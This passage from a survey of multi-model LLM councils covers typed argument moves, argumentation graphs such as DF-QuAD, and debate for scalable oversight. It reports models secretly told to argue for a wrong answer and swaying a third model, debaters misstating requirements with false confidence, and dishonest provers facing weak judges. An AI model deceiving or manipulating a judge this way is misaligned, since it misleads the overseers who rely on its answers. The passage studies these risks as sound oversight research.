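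"Concede" means less here than in a dialogue game. Members use it to agree with any earlier move, including one that matches what they already thought, so a concession is not necessarily a change of mind. Stan and Napoletano define a move for withdrawing a claim in their general scheme, but the protocol in their experiments does not include it.

The paper reports 38,351 proposals, 21,282 concessions and 2,378 challenges across 6,900 sessions. About 20,700 of the proposals came from the first round, when members could only propose. In later rounds, roughly half of the moves were concessions, 43% were proposals and 6% were challenges, or about one challenge for every three sessions. Challenges were probably rare partly because members often agreed from the start and had nothing to challenge. But the format also makes it easy to disagree without objecting. A proposal isn't directed at another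 member's answer, so a member that rejects an answer can propose its own again without saying what is wrong with the other's reasoning. Designers who want more objections may have to require them, for example by accepting a repeated proposal only with a challenge to the competing answer.

### Rejecting malformed moves

The labels are only useful if members fill them in correctly. In DCI, a program compares each move with a template of the required fields and permitted values. If a move doesn't fit, the program rejects it and prompts the member again. Stan and Napoletano use a *protocol automaton*, a small program that tracks the stage of the session and accepts only the moves allowed at that stage. If B sent a challenge without naming a target, such a checker would return it, and the challenge would enter the record only after B added the number of A's claim. The same check can catch an unknown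 type of move or a target that doesn't exist.

Some models can't meet these requirements. Stan and Napoletano also planned a council of small models, but two of the three they had picked didn't follow the format. One wrote JSON with the wrong fields, and the other tried to call external tools and returned nothing. They found this out before the experiment began, with a test that cost less than a cent. They concluded that whether a small model could take part depended more on following the format than on ability at the task.

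Stronger models can have trouble too. Prakash had to switch off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, because the extra text caused errors when the program read the moves. All members worked without it, which may have reduced their accuracy. Rejecting bad moves did not prevent all damage either. In several of DCI's low-scoring sessions, a malformed output at an early stage spoiled the later stages.

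### The patch review as a record

The review of the patch might look like this in the three-move format, if members may make more than one move per round:

| No. | Member | Move | Target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Propose | – | The patch fixes the crash. |
| 2 | A | Propose | – | The patch changes nothing else. |
| 3 | B | Challenge | 2 | Callers that pass an empty list now get an error. |
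| 4 | C | Concede | 1 | Agrees that the crash is gone. |
| 5 | A | Challenge | 3 | A test covers empty lists, and it passes. |

A has split its claim in two, so C can accept the first half while B attacks the second. A answers B with a challenge because the format has no move for defending a claim. A would probably label that answer *ground* in DCI and write it as a claim with a "since" in PERSUASIO.

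After move 5, a program can report that claim 1 has no objections and that claim 2 has one, which A has replied to, and that B has not yet answered the reply. If B accepts the test, it concedes move 5, and A remains committed to both claims. If the test passes the empty list to a different function, B can challenge move 5. If A had conceded move 3, it would have had to give up claim 2 but could have kept claim 1.

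### What a usable objection contains

A usable objection contains a target, a ground and a statement of what would settle it. If B had written only that the patch "may have side effects", A would not know which behaviour B meant or why B expected a problem, and no test A could run would settle the matter. A usable version might read: "Claim 2 is wrong, because callers that pass an empty list now get an error. To settle this, make the same call with the old and the new version and compare the results."

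The target keeps anyone from counting B's objection against the whole patch. The ground gives A something to check or dispute. Reviewers most easily leave out the last part, but it is often the most useful because it fixes in advance what counts as an answer. A's test settles the objection only if it makes the call that B described and compares the result with the old behaviour. Without that condition, A could point to any test that uses an empty list, and they could argue for several rounds about whether it is relevant.

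Neither design requires a challenge to include all three parts: a target, evidence and what would settle the point. Stan and Napoletano require a target, a reason and evidence, but not what would settle the point. DCI's moves have a target and a text but no separate field for evidence. What would resolve a disagreement appears only in DCI's workspace, once someone has recorded the disagreement as a tension. Adding the missing fields to either format would be easy.

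Some objections can't be tested, such as B's objection that the patch makes the code harder to read. B can still name what would resolve the objection, for example a shorter function or the maintainer's agreement. If B can't name anything, further rounds are unlikely to help.

### A moderator and a human participant

People in a council are unlikely to fill in data fields. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a website where a person discusses a topic with two language models in ordinary prose. A third model moderates by setting the agenda, asking for clarification, summing up progress and assigning turns. A fourth follows the conversation and shows the user a summary, the points of agreement, the open questions and a map of the arguments.

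The site uses types only in its instructions to one of the two debating models, Llama 3.3. These instructions describe four roles (propose, argue, counter and collaborate) and tell Llama to pick one for each reply without mentioning which. The other model, Command R, did badly with long instructions and received a shorter set without these roles. The labels may help Llama write a focused reply, but the record doesn't include them.

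The list of open questions therefore depends on how the fourth model reads the conversation. If it misses B's objection, the list will omit it, and the user has no reason to suspect the omission. The instructions for the argument map cover claims and their supporting reasons, but not objections. With typed moves, the program could find every unanswered challenge by checking each move's target.

Turkstra and colleagues had a similar problem with their moderator, which could not reliably apply all the turn-taking rules, so they moved the most important ones into ordinary program code. Nobody may speak twice in a row, the user speaks at least once every three turns, and each model contributes at least once every five. The moderator chooses the next speaker only when these rules leave the choice open. The models were also told to point out fallacies, but they tended to respond to bad arguments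 by changing the subject or stressing a more relevant claim. If a council depends on a rule, such as one that every challenge needs a reply, enforcing it in code is safer than relying on a model to follow it.

Twelve people tried the site. All found it easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives, though one remarked that the models sometimes seemed to agree too readily with the user. The study did not compare the site with a single chatbot, so it can't show that the additional models improved anyone's reasoning. It suggests that people are comfortable in a moderated discussion with several models as long as they can write normally. PERSUASIO offers a possible compromise. It shows human participants the permitted replies, lets them write freely and labels the text afterwards. Asking them to confirm the label would guard against misreadings.

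### Well-formed but wrong

A program can check that an objection has a target and a reason, but not that the reason is true. One of the weakest models Stan and Napoletano tried, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, followed the format in all 16 trial runs. But only about 43% of its first answers to true-or-false questions were right, which is worse than chance. The evidence field doesn't solve this, because a model can enter an invented source as easily as a real one.

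Members can also mislead with moves that follow the rules. In another experiment, Stan and Napoletano secretly told two of the three members to argue against the right answer. One question asked which psychological concept explained a person's feelings. The third member correctly answered "relative deprivation". The other two each filed a challenge against it, and the third member switched to their wrong answer, all without anyone breaking the rules.

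Other objections are true but don't matter. Prakash noticed that on routine tasks, DCI's members produced artificial tensions about problems with clear answers. This is unsurprising, since one member has the job of finding fault and the workspace has a section for disagreements. B could object that a variable in the patch has a misleading name, and the program would keep asking A for a reply, just as it does for the objection about the empty list. Labels make it possible to count open objections, but the count is a poor measure of how much is wrong with a claim.

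A record also can't contain objections that nobody raised. Members rarely challenged each other in the sessions that Stan and Napoletano counted, so when a claim has no objections, all three members may have examined it and found it sound, or none of them may have examined it.

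## Working out which claims survive the objections

A council that knows which objections are still open must also decide whether each claim stands. In the patch review, B objected to claim 2 (that the patch changes nothing else), and A attacked the objection by pointing to a test. A program can work out what this exchange means for claim 2 because every move names its target. The program treats claims and objections as points in a graph, draws an arrow for each attack, and applies fixed rules that give every point a status.

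### Accept, reject, repeat

Most such rules go back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung's theory treats an argument as a point in the graph and ignores its wording. The argument's status depends only on what attacks it, what attacks those attackers, and so on. Dung takes the idea from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best."

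The most cautious way to apply this is to compute the *grounded* set, which a program can do in three steps:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has only rejected attackers, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

Any argument that is neither accepted nor defeated is undecided. In the patch review, nothing attacks claim 1 or A's reply about the test (move 5), so the program accepts both. The reply defeats B's objection. Claim 2 then has no remaining attacker, so the program accepts it too. Suppose B files a sixth move, saying that the test passes the empty list to a different function. Nothing attacks this move, so it defeats A's reply. B's objection is then restored and defeats claim 2.

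Some disputes contain no unattacked argument for the program to start from. In Dung's example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded set is empty. Dung also defines a more permissive option, the *preferred* set, which contains as many arguments as possible, provided that they don't attack each other and that together they counter every attacker. Nixon's case has two preferred sets, one for each view. The same problem arises when two council members propose different answers to the same question. Until someone finds an objection to one answer that nobody can rebut, the grounded set contains neither, which describes the dispute accurately but leaves the council without a verdict.

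The method has two weaknesses for a council. In a session with a fixed number of rounds, whoever moves last can decide the outcome, because nobody has a chance to reply. An unanswered objection also defeats a claim, however weak the objection is. If B also challenged claim 2 because a variable has a misleading name, and A didn't reply, claim 2 would be defeated.

### Starting strengths and supports

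Graded versions of the graph deal with weak objections by giving every argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. They also allow arguments to support others. Such a graph is called a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*. A rule calculates each argument's final strength from its starting strength and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

Researchers have mostly used a rule called DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") with language models. Rago, Toni and colleagues developed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to help people make complicated decisions. It first combines the attackers and supporters, then adjusts the starting strength, a two-step form that *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) calls modular.

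If an argument's attackers have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined attack is

attack = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

The same formula gives the combined support, and either value is 0 if there are no such arguments. The final strength is then

- start − start × (attack − support), if the attack is at least as strong as the support;
- start + (1 − start) × (support − attack), if the support is stronger.

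The program begins with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their starting strengths, and works its way up to the claim.

Suppose that claim 2 starts at 0.6 and B's objection at 0.5. Without a reply, the claim falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If A's reply has a strength of 0.8, the objection falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and the claim recovers to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.54. With a pass mark of 0.5, the claim fails before the reply and passes after it. It doesn't return all the way to 0.6, because a reply of 0.8 leaves some of the objection standing. (A strength of 0.54 does not mean a 54% chance that the claim is true. Stan and Napoletano describe such values as margins, not probabilities.)

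Repeated objections can distort the result. If C restates B's objection, also at 0.5, the combined attack is 0.75 and the claim falls to 0.15. If A then replies only to B's version, the claim recovers only to 0.27. A council that uses this rule needs to merge duplicate objections or count a reply to one against all of them.

The choice of rule can also change the verdict. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) gives the formula for an alternative to DF-QuAD, the quadratic energy model, in which weak attacks reduce a claim's strength less. In the patch example, the claim falls from 0.6 to 0.48 after the objection and rises to 0.55 after the reply, so both rules give the same verdicts. But if the claim had started at 0.7, the unanswered objection would have reduced it to 0.35 under DF-QuAD, so it would fail, and to 0.56 under the quadratic energy model, so it would pass.

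### One model argues both sides

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a single language model build such a graph. The model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it, or declines if it can't produce a convincing one. In a separate step, it rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. A deeper version adds an argument for and against each of the first two, for a total of six.

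In one example, the claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral rated the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, at 0.85. It rated the opposing argument, which mentioned a lack of access to precise historical records, at 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75 and the system called it true, but Mixtral called it false when asked directly. The opposing argument is only a reason to be unsure about the claim, not to think it false. The two arguments also changed the claim's strength very little. It must have started at about 0.71 to end at 0.75, so most of the final strength came from Mixtral's initial opinion. From a neutral 0.5, it would have reached only 0.575.

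Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models, with one argument on each side.

| Method (average accuracy, %) | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
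|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Ask for a confidence in the claim | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Arguments, model sets the claim's start | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the argument graphs perform comparably to step-by-step reasoning and also explain their verdicts. That is fair for the version in the last row, but that version also scores within about one point of asking the model for its confidence without any arguments. When the claim starts at 0.5 and only the arguments can move it, accuracy drops by 3 to 7 points, and the deeper graphs recover less than 2 of those points. The arguments carry some information, since guessing would score 50%, but less than the model's own opinion of the claim. The pattern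 was the same with a stronger model. On MedClaim, GPT-4o scored 85% when asked directly, 83% with arguments and a starting strength it set itself, and 74% with arguments and a neutral start.

### Trees from several models

A council should have an advantage here, because different models may produce different arguments. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Each model wrote up to three arguments about a claim without seeing the others' work, and chose whether its arguments would support or attack the claim. In the deeper version, each also wrote up to three arguments about every argument in its first layer. A program then merged the three models' trees of arguments into one.

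A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, rated the arguments for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity by choosing one of seven labels, which the program converted to numbers. In one version the claim started with a score of 0.5, and in another GPT-4o mini also rated how true the claim was. DF-QuAD then produced the verdict, with a pass mark of 0.5. The models submitted their arguments once, with no rounds of discussion.

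The tests used 500 claims from each of the same three collections. The results below are for trees with one layer of arguments.

| Method (accuracy, %) | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the three | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Vote over three separate trees, claim starts at 0.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
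| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Vote over three separate trees, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

In the best result for councils, one merged tree beats a vote over three separate trees in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Both methods start from the same kinds of arguments and use the same scorer, so pooling the models' reasons seems to work slightly better than counting their separate verdicts.

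MArgE compares less favourably with a plain majority vote. With a neutral start, it is 5.3 points ahead on StrategyClaim, roughly level on MedClaim and slightly behind on TruthfulClaim. It also used GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the four models, to rate all the arguments, an advantage the vote did not have.

Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, far more than any other design choice. With that rating included, MArgE beats GPT-4o mini alone by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 0.3 on StrategyClaim, but loses by 4.5 on MedClaim. A second layer of arguments increases the lead on StrategyClaim to 1.0 point and reduces the deficit on MedClaim to 2.7. With 500 claims per set, chance can move each figure by three or four points. Ng and colleagues also report the better of two ways of merging for each result, which slightly favours their method. The arguments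 of three small models added little to GPT-4o mini's accuracy, and they seem to have lowered it on medical questions.

One of the two merging methods combined arguments with similar meanings. This should have prevented the double counting in the patch example, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Perhaps repetition is useful when models work independently, since an argument that occurs to all three may be more likely to be right. If so, a council should merge C's objection with B's if C copied it, but not necessarily if C found it independently.

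Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate in which two of the small models argued opposite sides and GPT-4o mini judged. With the same pairs of models, MArgE's two-layer trees beat every arrangement of the debate on StrategyClaim and MedClaim. On TruthfulClaim, the best arrangement of the debate beat them for all three pairs, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. But the debate's accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the truth. With Llama and Phi, it ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% on TruthfulClaim. MArgE avoids this problem because it assigns no sides.

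### Exact arithmetic, guessed inputs

Given the same graph and the same starting strengths, DF-QuAD always returns the same answer, and anyone can check it with a calculator. But the starting strengths are a model's guesses. In the patch example, claim 2 passes with 0.54 only because a model rated A's reply at 0.8. The claim would fail if that rating were below 0.67.

A difference of that size could come from wording alone. In a follow-up study, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to rate differently worded versions of the same argument. The ratings had an average variance of 0.013, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11.

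The same study measured how useful such ratings are. The system sorted claims into true, false and uncertain, where "uncertain" meant a final strength between one third and two thirds. Every version in the table used the same arguments, written by Qwen3-8B, and gave each claim a starting strength of 0.5. One test had 750 claims divided equally among the three verdicts. The other had 1,746 real-world claims, and its scores give each verdict equal weight. Guessing would score about 33% on both.

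| Source of the verdict (accuracy, %) | 750 balanced claims | 1,746 real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, all rated 0.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Arguments, rated by Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Arguments, rated by a trained scorer | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B asked directly | 63.5 | 45.4 |

If every argument has the same strength, only the number on each side matters. Qwen3-8B's ratings improved on this count by 3 points in one test and barely at all in the other. A scorer trained on claims with known answers did much better and slightly beat asking the model directly. Other ways of training Qwen3-8B to answer directly came within 2 points of the scorer on the first test and beat it by 2.5 points on the second.

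The trained scorer may not have learned to recognise good arguments. When the researchers gave it arguments in a known order of quality, its ratings matched that order less well than those of Qwen3-8B without the training (a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.88). The scorer is also given the claim, so it may have learned to predict whether the claim is true and rate the arguments to match. That would explain why its verdicts improved while its ranking of arguments got worse. Adding training on the order of arguments raised the correlation to 0.92 but reduced accuracy on the balanced claims to 58.4%.

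The links between arguments can be wrong, as well as the strengths. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could work out the structure of a debate from its text. They took 19 online debates and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, for which other researchers had already mapped the attacks and supports. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B the arguments as a numbered list, without the links, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared each ranking with one from QuAD (DF-QuAD's predecessor), which used the links and gave every argument a starting strength of 0.5.

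With a simple instruction, the average rank correlation was 0.11 on both collections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With three step-by-step worked examples, it rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. The two long acts, with 39 and 33 arguments, were harder than the short one with 11. Shuffling the list without changing any links lowered Llama's correlation when it was given worked examples, from 0.45 to 0.34 on the debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Llama had apparently relied partly on the order of the conversation to work out which argument answered which.

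These correlations probably understate what the models can do. QuAD did not take the content of the arguments into account, so a model that correctly ranked a false argument low could get a lower correlation as a result. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. However, DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason at length, did no better than the others on the play and worse on the debates.

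The models' attempts to reconstruct the links are a more direct test. A link counted as correct only if the model named both arguments and correctly labelled it as an attack or a support. With worked examples, the average F1 score reached 0.71 on the online debates and 0.59 on the play, compared with 0.31 and 0.36 without them. A model that builds the graph afterwards from a plain transcript will therefore get many links wrong.

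Typed moves avoid much of this because B names the claim it is attacking, so nobody has to infer it. But B can still be wrong about whether its objection bears on that claim. In the Kepler example, the argument about missing records was labeled "attack" and named the right claim, but it was no evidence that the claim was false.

### Contesting a node

The main reply to these problems is that people can see the guesses and correct them. Freedman and colleagues describe a case where Mixtral wrongly called a claim false because it rated an opposing argument at 0.9. A reader who noticed a fallacy in that argument could lower its rating to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true. In the patch review, a maintainer could open A's test, find that it calls a different function, and set the strength of the reply to 0. B's objection would return to 0.5 and claim 2 would fall to 0.30. When a chair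 has written the verdict in prose, a maintainer can complain about the test and ask for a new answer, but there is no guarantee that the new answer will take the complaint into account correctly.

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the strength of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the strength of one on the other side never increases it. The same holds for adding new arguments. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks. A's reply is on the claim's side because it attacks an attack.

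The guarantee covers only the direction in which a correction moves the verdict. A mistaken correction moves it just as reliably as a good one, and a small correction may not be enough to cross the pass mark. Checking also takes time, because a two-layer tree from three models can contain 36 arguments, each with a rating, though a program can identify the ones that affect the result most. Neither *MArgE* nor the two studies by Freedman's group tested whether people find the errors in these graphs, and the follow-up study lists this as future work.

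The claim's own starting strength is particularly hard to contest. A reader can check A's reply by opening the test, but when GPT-4o mini rates a claim as true, the graph contains no reason for that rating. In MArgE, the claim's starting strength improved accuracy more than any other part of the design, so the arguments explain less of the verdict in the most accurate version.

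## Assigned advocates arguing before a judge

An argument graph can only weigh objections that members have made, and the members in Stan and Napoletano's experiments rarely made any. The advocate design requires an assigned member to object. In the patch review, B would have to attack the claim that the patch changes nothing else, even if B would otherwise have accepted it, and a judge would then decide between A and B.

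The judge may know less than either advocate. This matters for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models whose work people can't check unaided. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the code's author traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

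### Why the truth should have an advantage

The argument for this design depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can assess both. Alice and Bob don't mention beaches or most other considerations, because each picks only the argument most likely to win. If both choose well, this single line of argument is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

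In theory, this lets the judge decide much harder questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only test one number at a time. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 30 splits the judge tests the one remaining number. Irving and colleagues prove that ideal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes such counts. A judge who checks a single model's answer is limited to NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify.

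The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge gets the last point right. The debaters also can't lie about material they reveal to the judge. The experiment in the 2018 paper met this condition because two agents competed by showing a simple classifier pixels from a handwritten digit, and a pixel can't misrepresent the image. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The result provides little evidence about debates in ordinary language, where a sentence can easily misrepresent a story or a patch.

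### When the judge can't see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between assigned advocates on hard questions about science fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of a model that could read the story each defended one answer for three rounds, in at most 150 words per turn. The judge could not read the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those quotations.

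Khan and colleagues compared this with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time.

| What the judge had (accuracy, %) | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| A debate | 76 | 88 |
| The story itself | 92.5 | not tested |

Debate helped both kinds of judge a great deal. Without reading the stories, the human judges scored close to the 89% that people who had read them scored on the hard questions in an earlier study. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

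The study also supports the claim that truth has an advantage in debate. Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. The same method made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, since a persuasive adviser with a wrong answer had no opponent.

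Much of the advantage came from the quotations. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the side with the wrong answer could make things up. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side on balance. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 got clearly worse after the second. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

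### When the judge sees everything

In most councils, the judge can read the same material as the members. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges that could read this material and judges that could not, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judge: the small Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

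In the three tasks that hid a text from the judge, debate beat both a single adviser and no help for every judge except Gemma, which did no better with debate than with no help. But every judge, even the weakest, was most accurate when it read the text itself. These results give no reason to hold a debate when the judge can read the material.

The benefit mostly disappeared on five tasks without a hidden text, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than answering directly (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap about 4% of the time). For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.1). One significant gain among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps on these tasks, especially since the other two, Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse with it. On the ninth task, which used images,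 debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also cut the debates from three turns to one and found no significant effect. It also didn't matter whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in sequence, even though speaking second gives a debater the last word.

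Both studies used models that were prompted, but not trained, to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Trained debaters may learn to use extra turns to expose false claims. But a council set up from existing models also uses prompted debaters, so these results are directly relevant to it.

### Looking for errors in finished work

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to reviewing a patch. Two models had to decide whether an answer by GPT-4 contained a mistake. GPT-4 had written maths problems to a specification, checked claims against evidence, or judged whether a question could be answered. About 62% of its answers contained mistakes. The judge was the same model as the first debater. It saw each task and answer in full.

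Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate. In the competitive kind, based on the design by Kenton and colleagues, each model tried to persuade the judge of its assigned side. In the consensus kind, the models tried to agree. Chen and colleagues devised the third kind, which they call collaborative. It also gives each model a side to defend, but takes place only if the models' first answers differ. Each debater lists tests that would settle the matter and applies them to both sides. It must also acknowledge its opponent's best point, name a possible flaw in its own argument and state its confidence. A program checks quotations for an exact match.

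The table shows average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 is a variant of F1 that puts more weight on finding every error than on avoiding false alarms.

| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
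| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate does far worse than one model working alone. The collaborative version does better than both, and in three of the four pairings it beats the better model of the pair by 2 to 3 points. Chen and colleagues report that it also beats repeated sampling and voting at equal cost.

However, F2 exaggerates these differences. Since most of the answers are faulty, a reviewer that flagged every answer would score about 89, more than any method in the table. In a separate single run on the maths problems, the reported scores imply that the collaborative council of GPT-4o mini and Llama flagged 135 of 140 answers, including 48 of the 53 sound ones. It was therefore right 66% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o mini alone and 58% for competitive debate. On the answerability task, the same calculation gives 64% for the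 collaborative council, 59% for the single model and 52% for competitive debate. Flagging every answer would be right 62% of the time on both tasks. Competitive debate still comes last, but by a smaller margin, and the collaborative council is clearly ahead of the single model only on the answerability task.

In the transcripts, debaters misread the task's requirements to suit their side and stated weak points with great confidence, which may be why competition did badly. Checking quotations did little about this. When Chen and colleagues removed the check from the collaborative version, its F2 score moved only from 86.20 to 86.15. Khan's judges depended on quotations because they had no other access to the story. Chen's judge had the source, and a debater could quote a requirement exactly and still misinterpret it.

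Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Debaters who care only about winning may end up sending messages that carry no information about the answer, so a sensible judge would ignore them. Chen and colleagues prove that competitive debate therefore isn't guaranteed to bring any improvement. They also prove that the collaborative version can never do worse than the competitive one, but this comparison assumes the worst outcome for competitive debaters and the best for collaborators. It also assumes that collaborators want to inform the judge, and prompting them to do so doesn't ensure it.

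### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always tell which half of the range Alice is lying about, but real debaters often can't locate the lie. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Bob therefore knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false, but he can't tell which. If he has to pick one to attack, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

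An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw somewhere in a large number of steps, and neither side can point to it. Beth Barnes described the problem in a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. It undermines the claim that lies are easy to refute, because a debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to show where.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, but they require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large patch, the debaters would have to document every part of the code in advance, which would remove the main advantage of debate, that the two sides examine only the disputed part.

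### Estimating instead of pointing

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the narrowing but changes the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only says how likely each claim is to be true, and the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The more the two agree, the larger the prover's initial reward.
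2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then lists a few subclaims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different answer to the question than its earlier estimate did, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it, with higher stakes.
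5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from that judgement.

Suppose A claims that a patch leaves all 1,000 functions in a program unchanged. B knows that exactly one has changed, but not which one. A divides the functions into ten equal groups and claims that each group is unchanged. Under the old rules, B would have to choose the group with the fault. Now B gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If A picks a group and divides it into ten again, B gives each smaller group 99%, and in the next round each single function 99.9%. A then picks one function to go to the judge and bets that B's estimate for it is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the function is unchanged, and A gains almost nothing because the estimate was only 0.1 percentage points too low. In the remaining case, A has picked the changed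 function and loses almost the entire stake, so on average A gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to zero with limited extra computation. If training leads both sides to their best strategies, the prover therefore answers almost all questions correctly.

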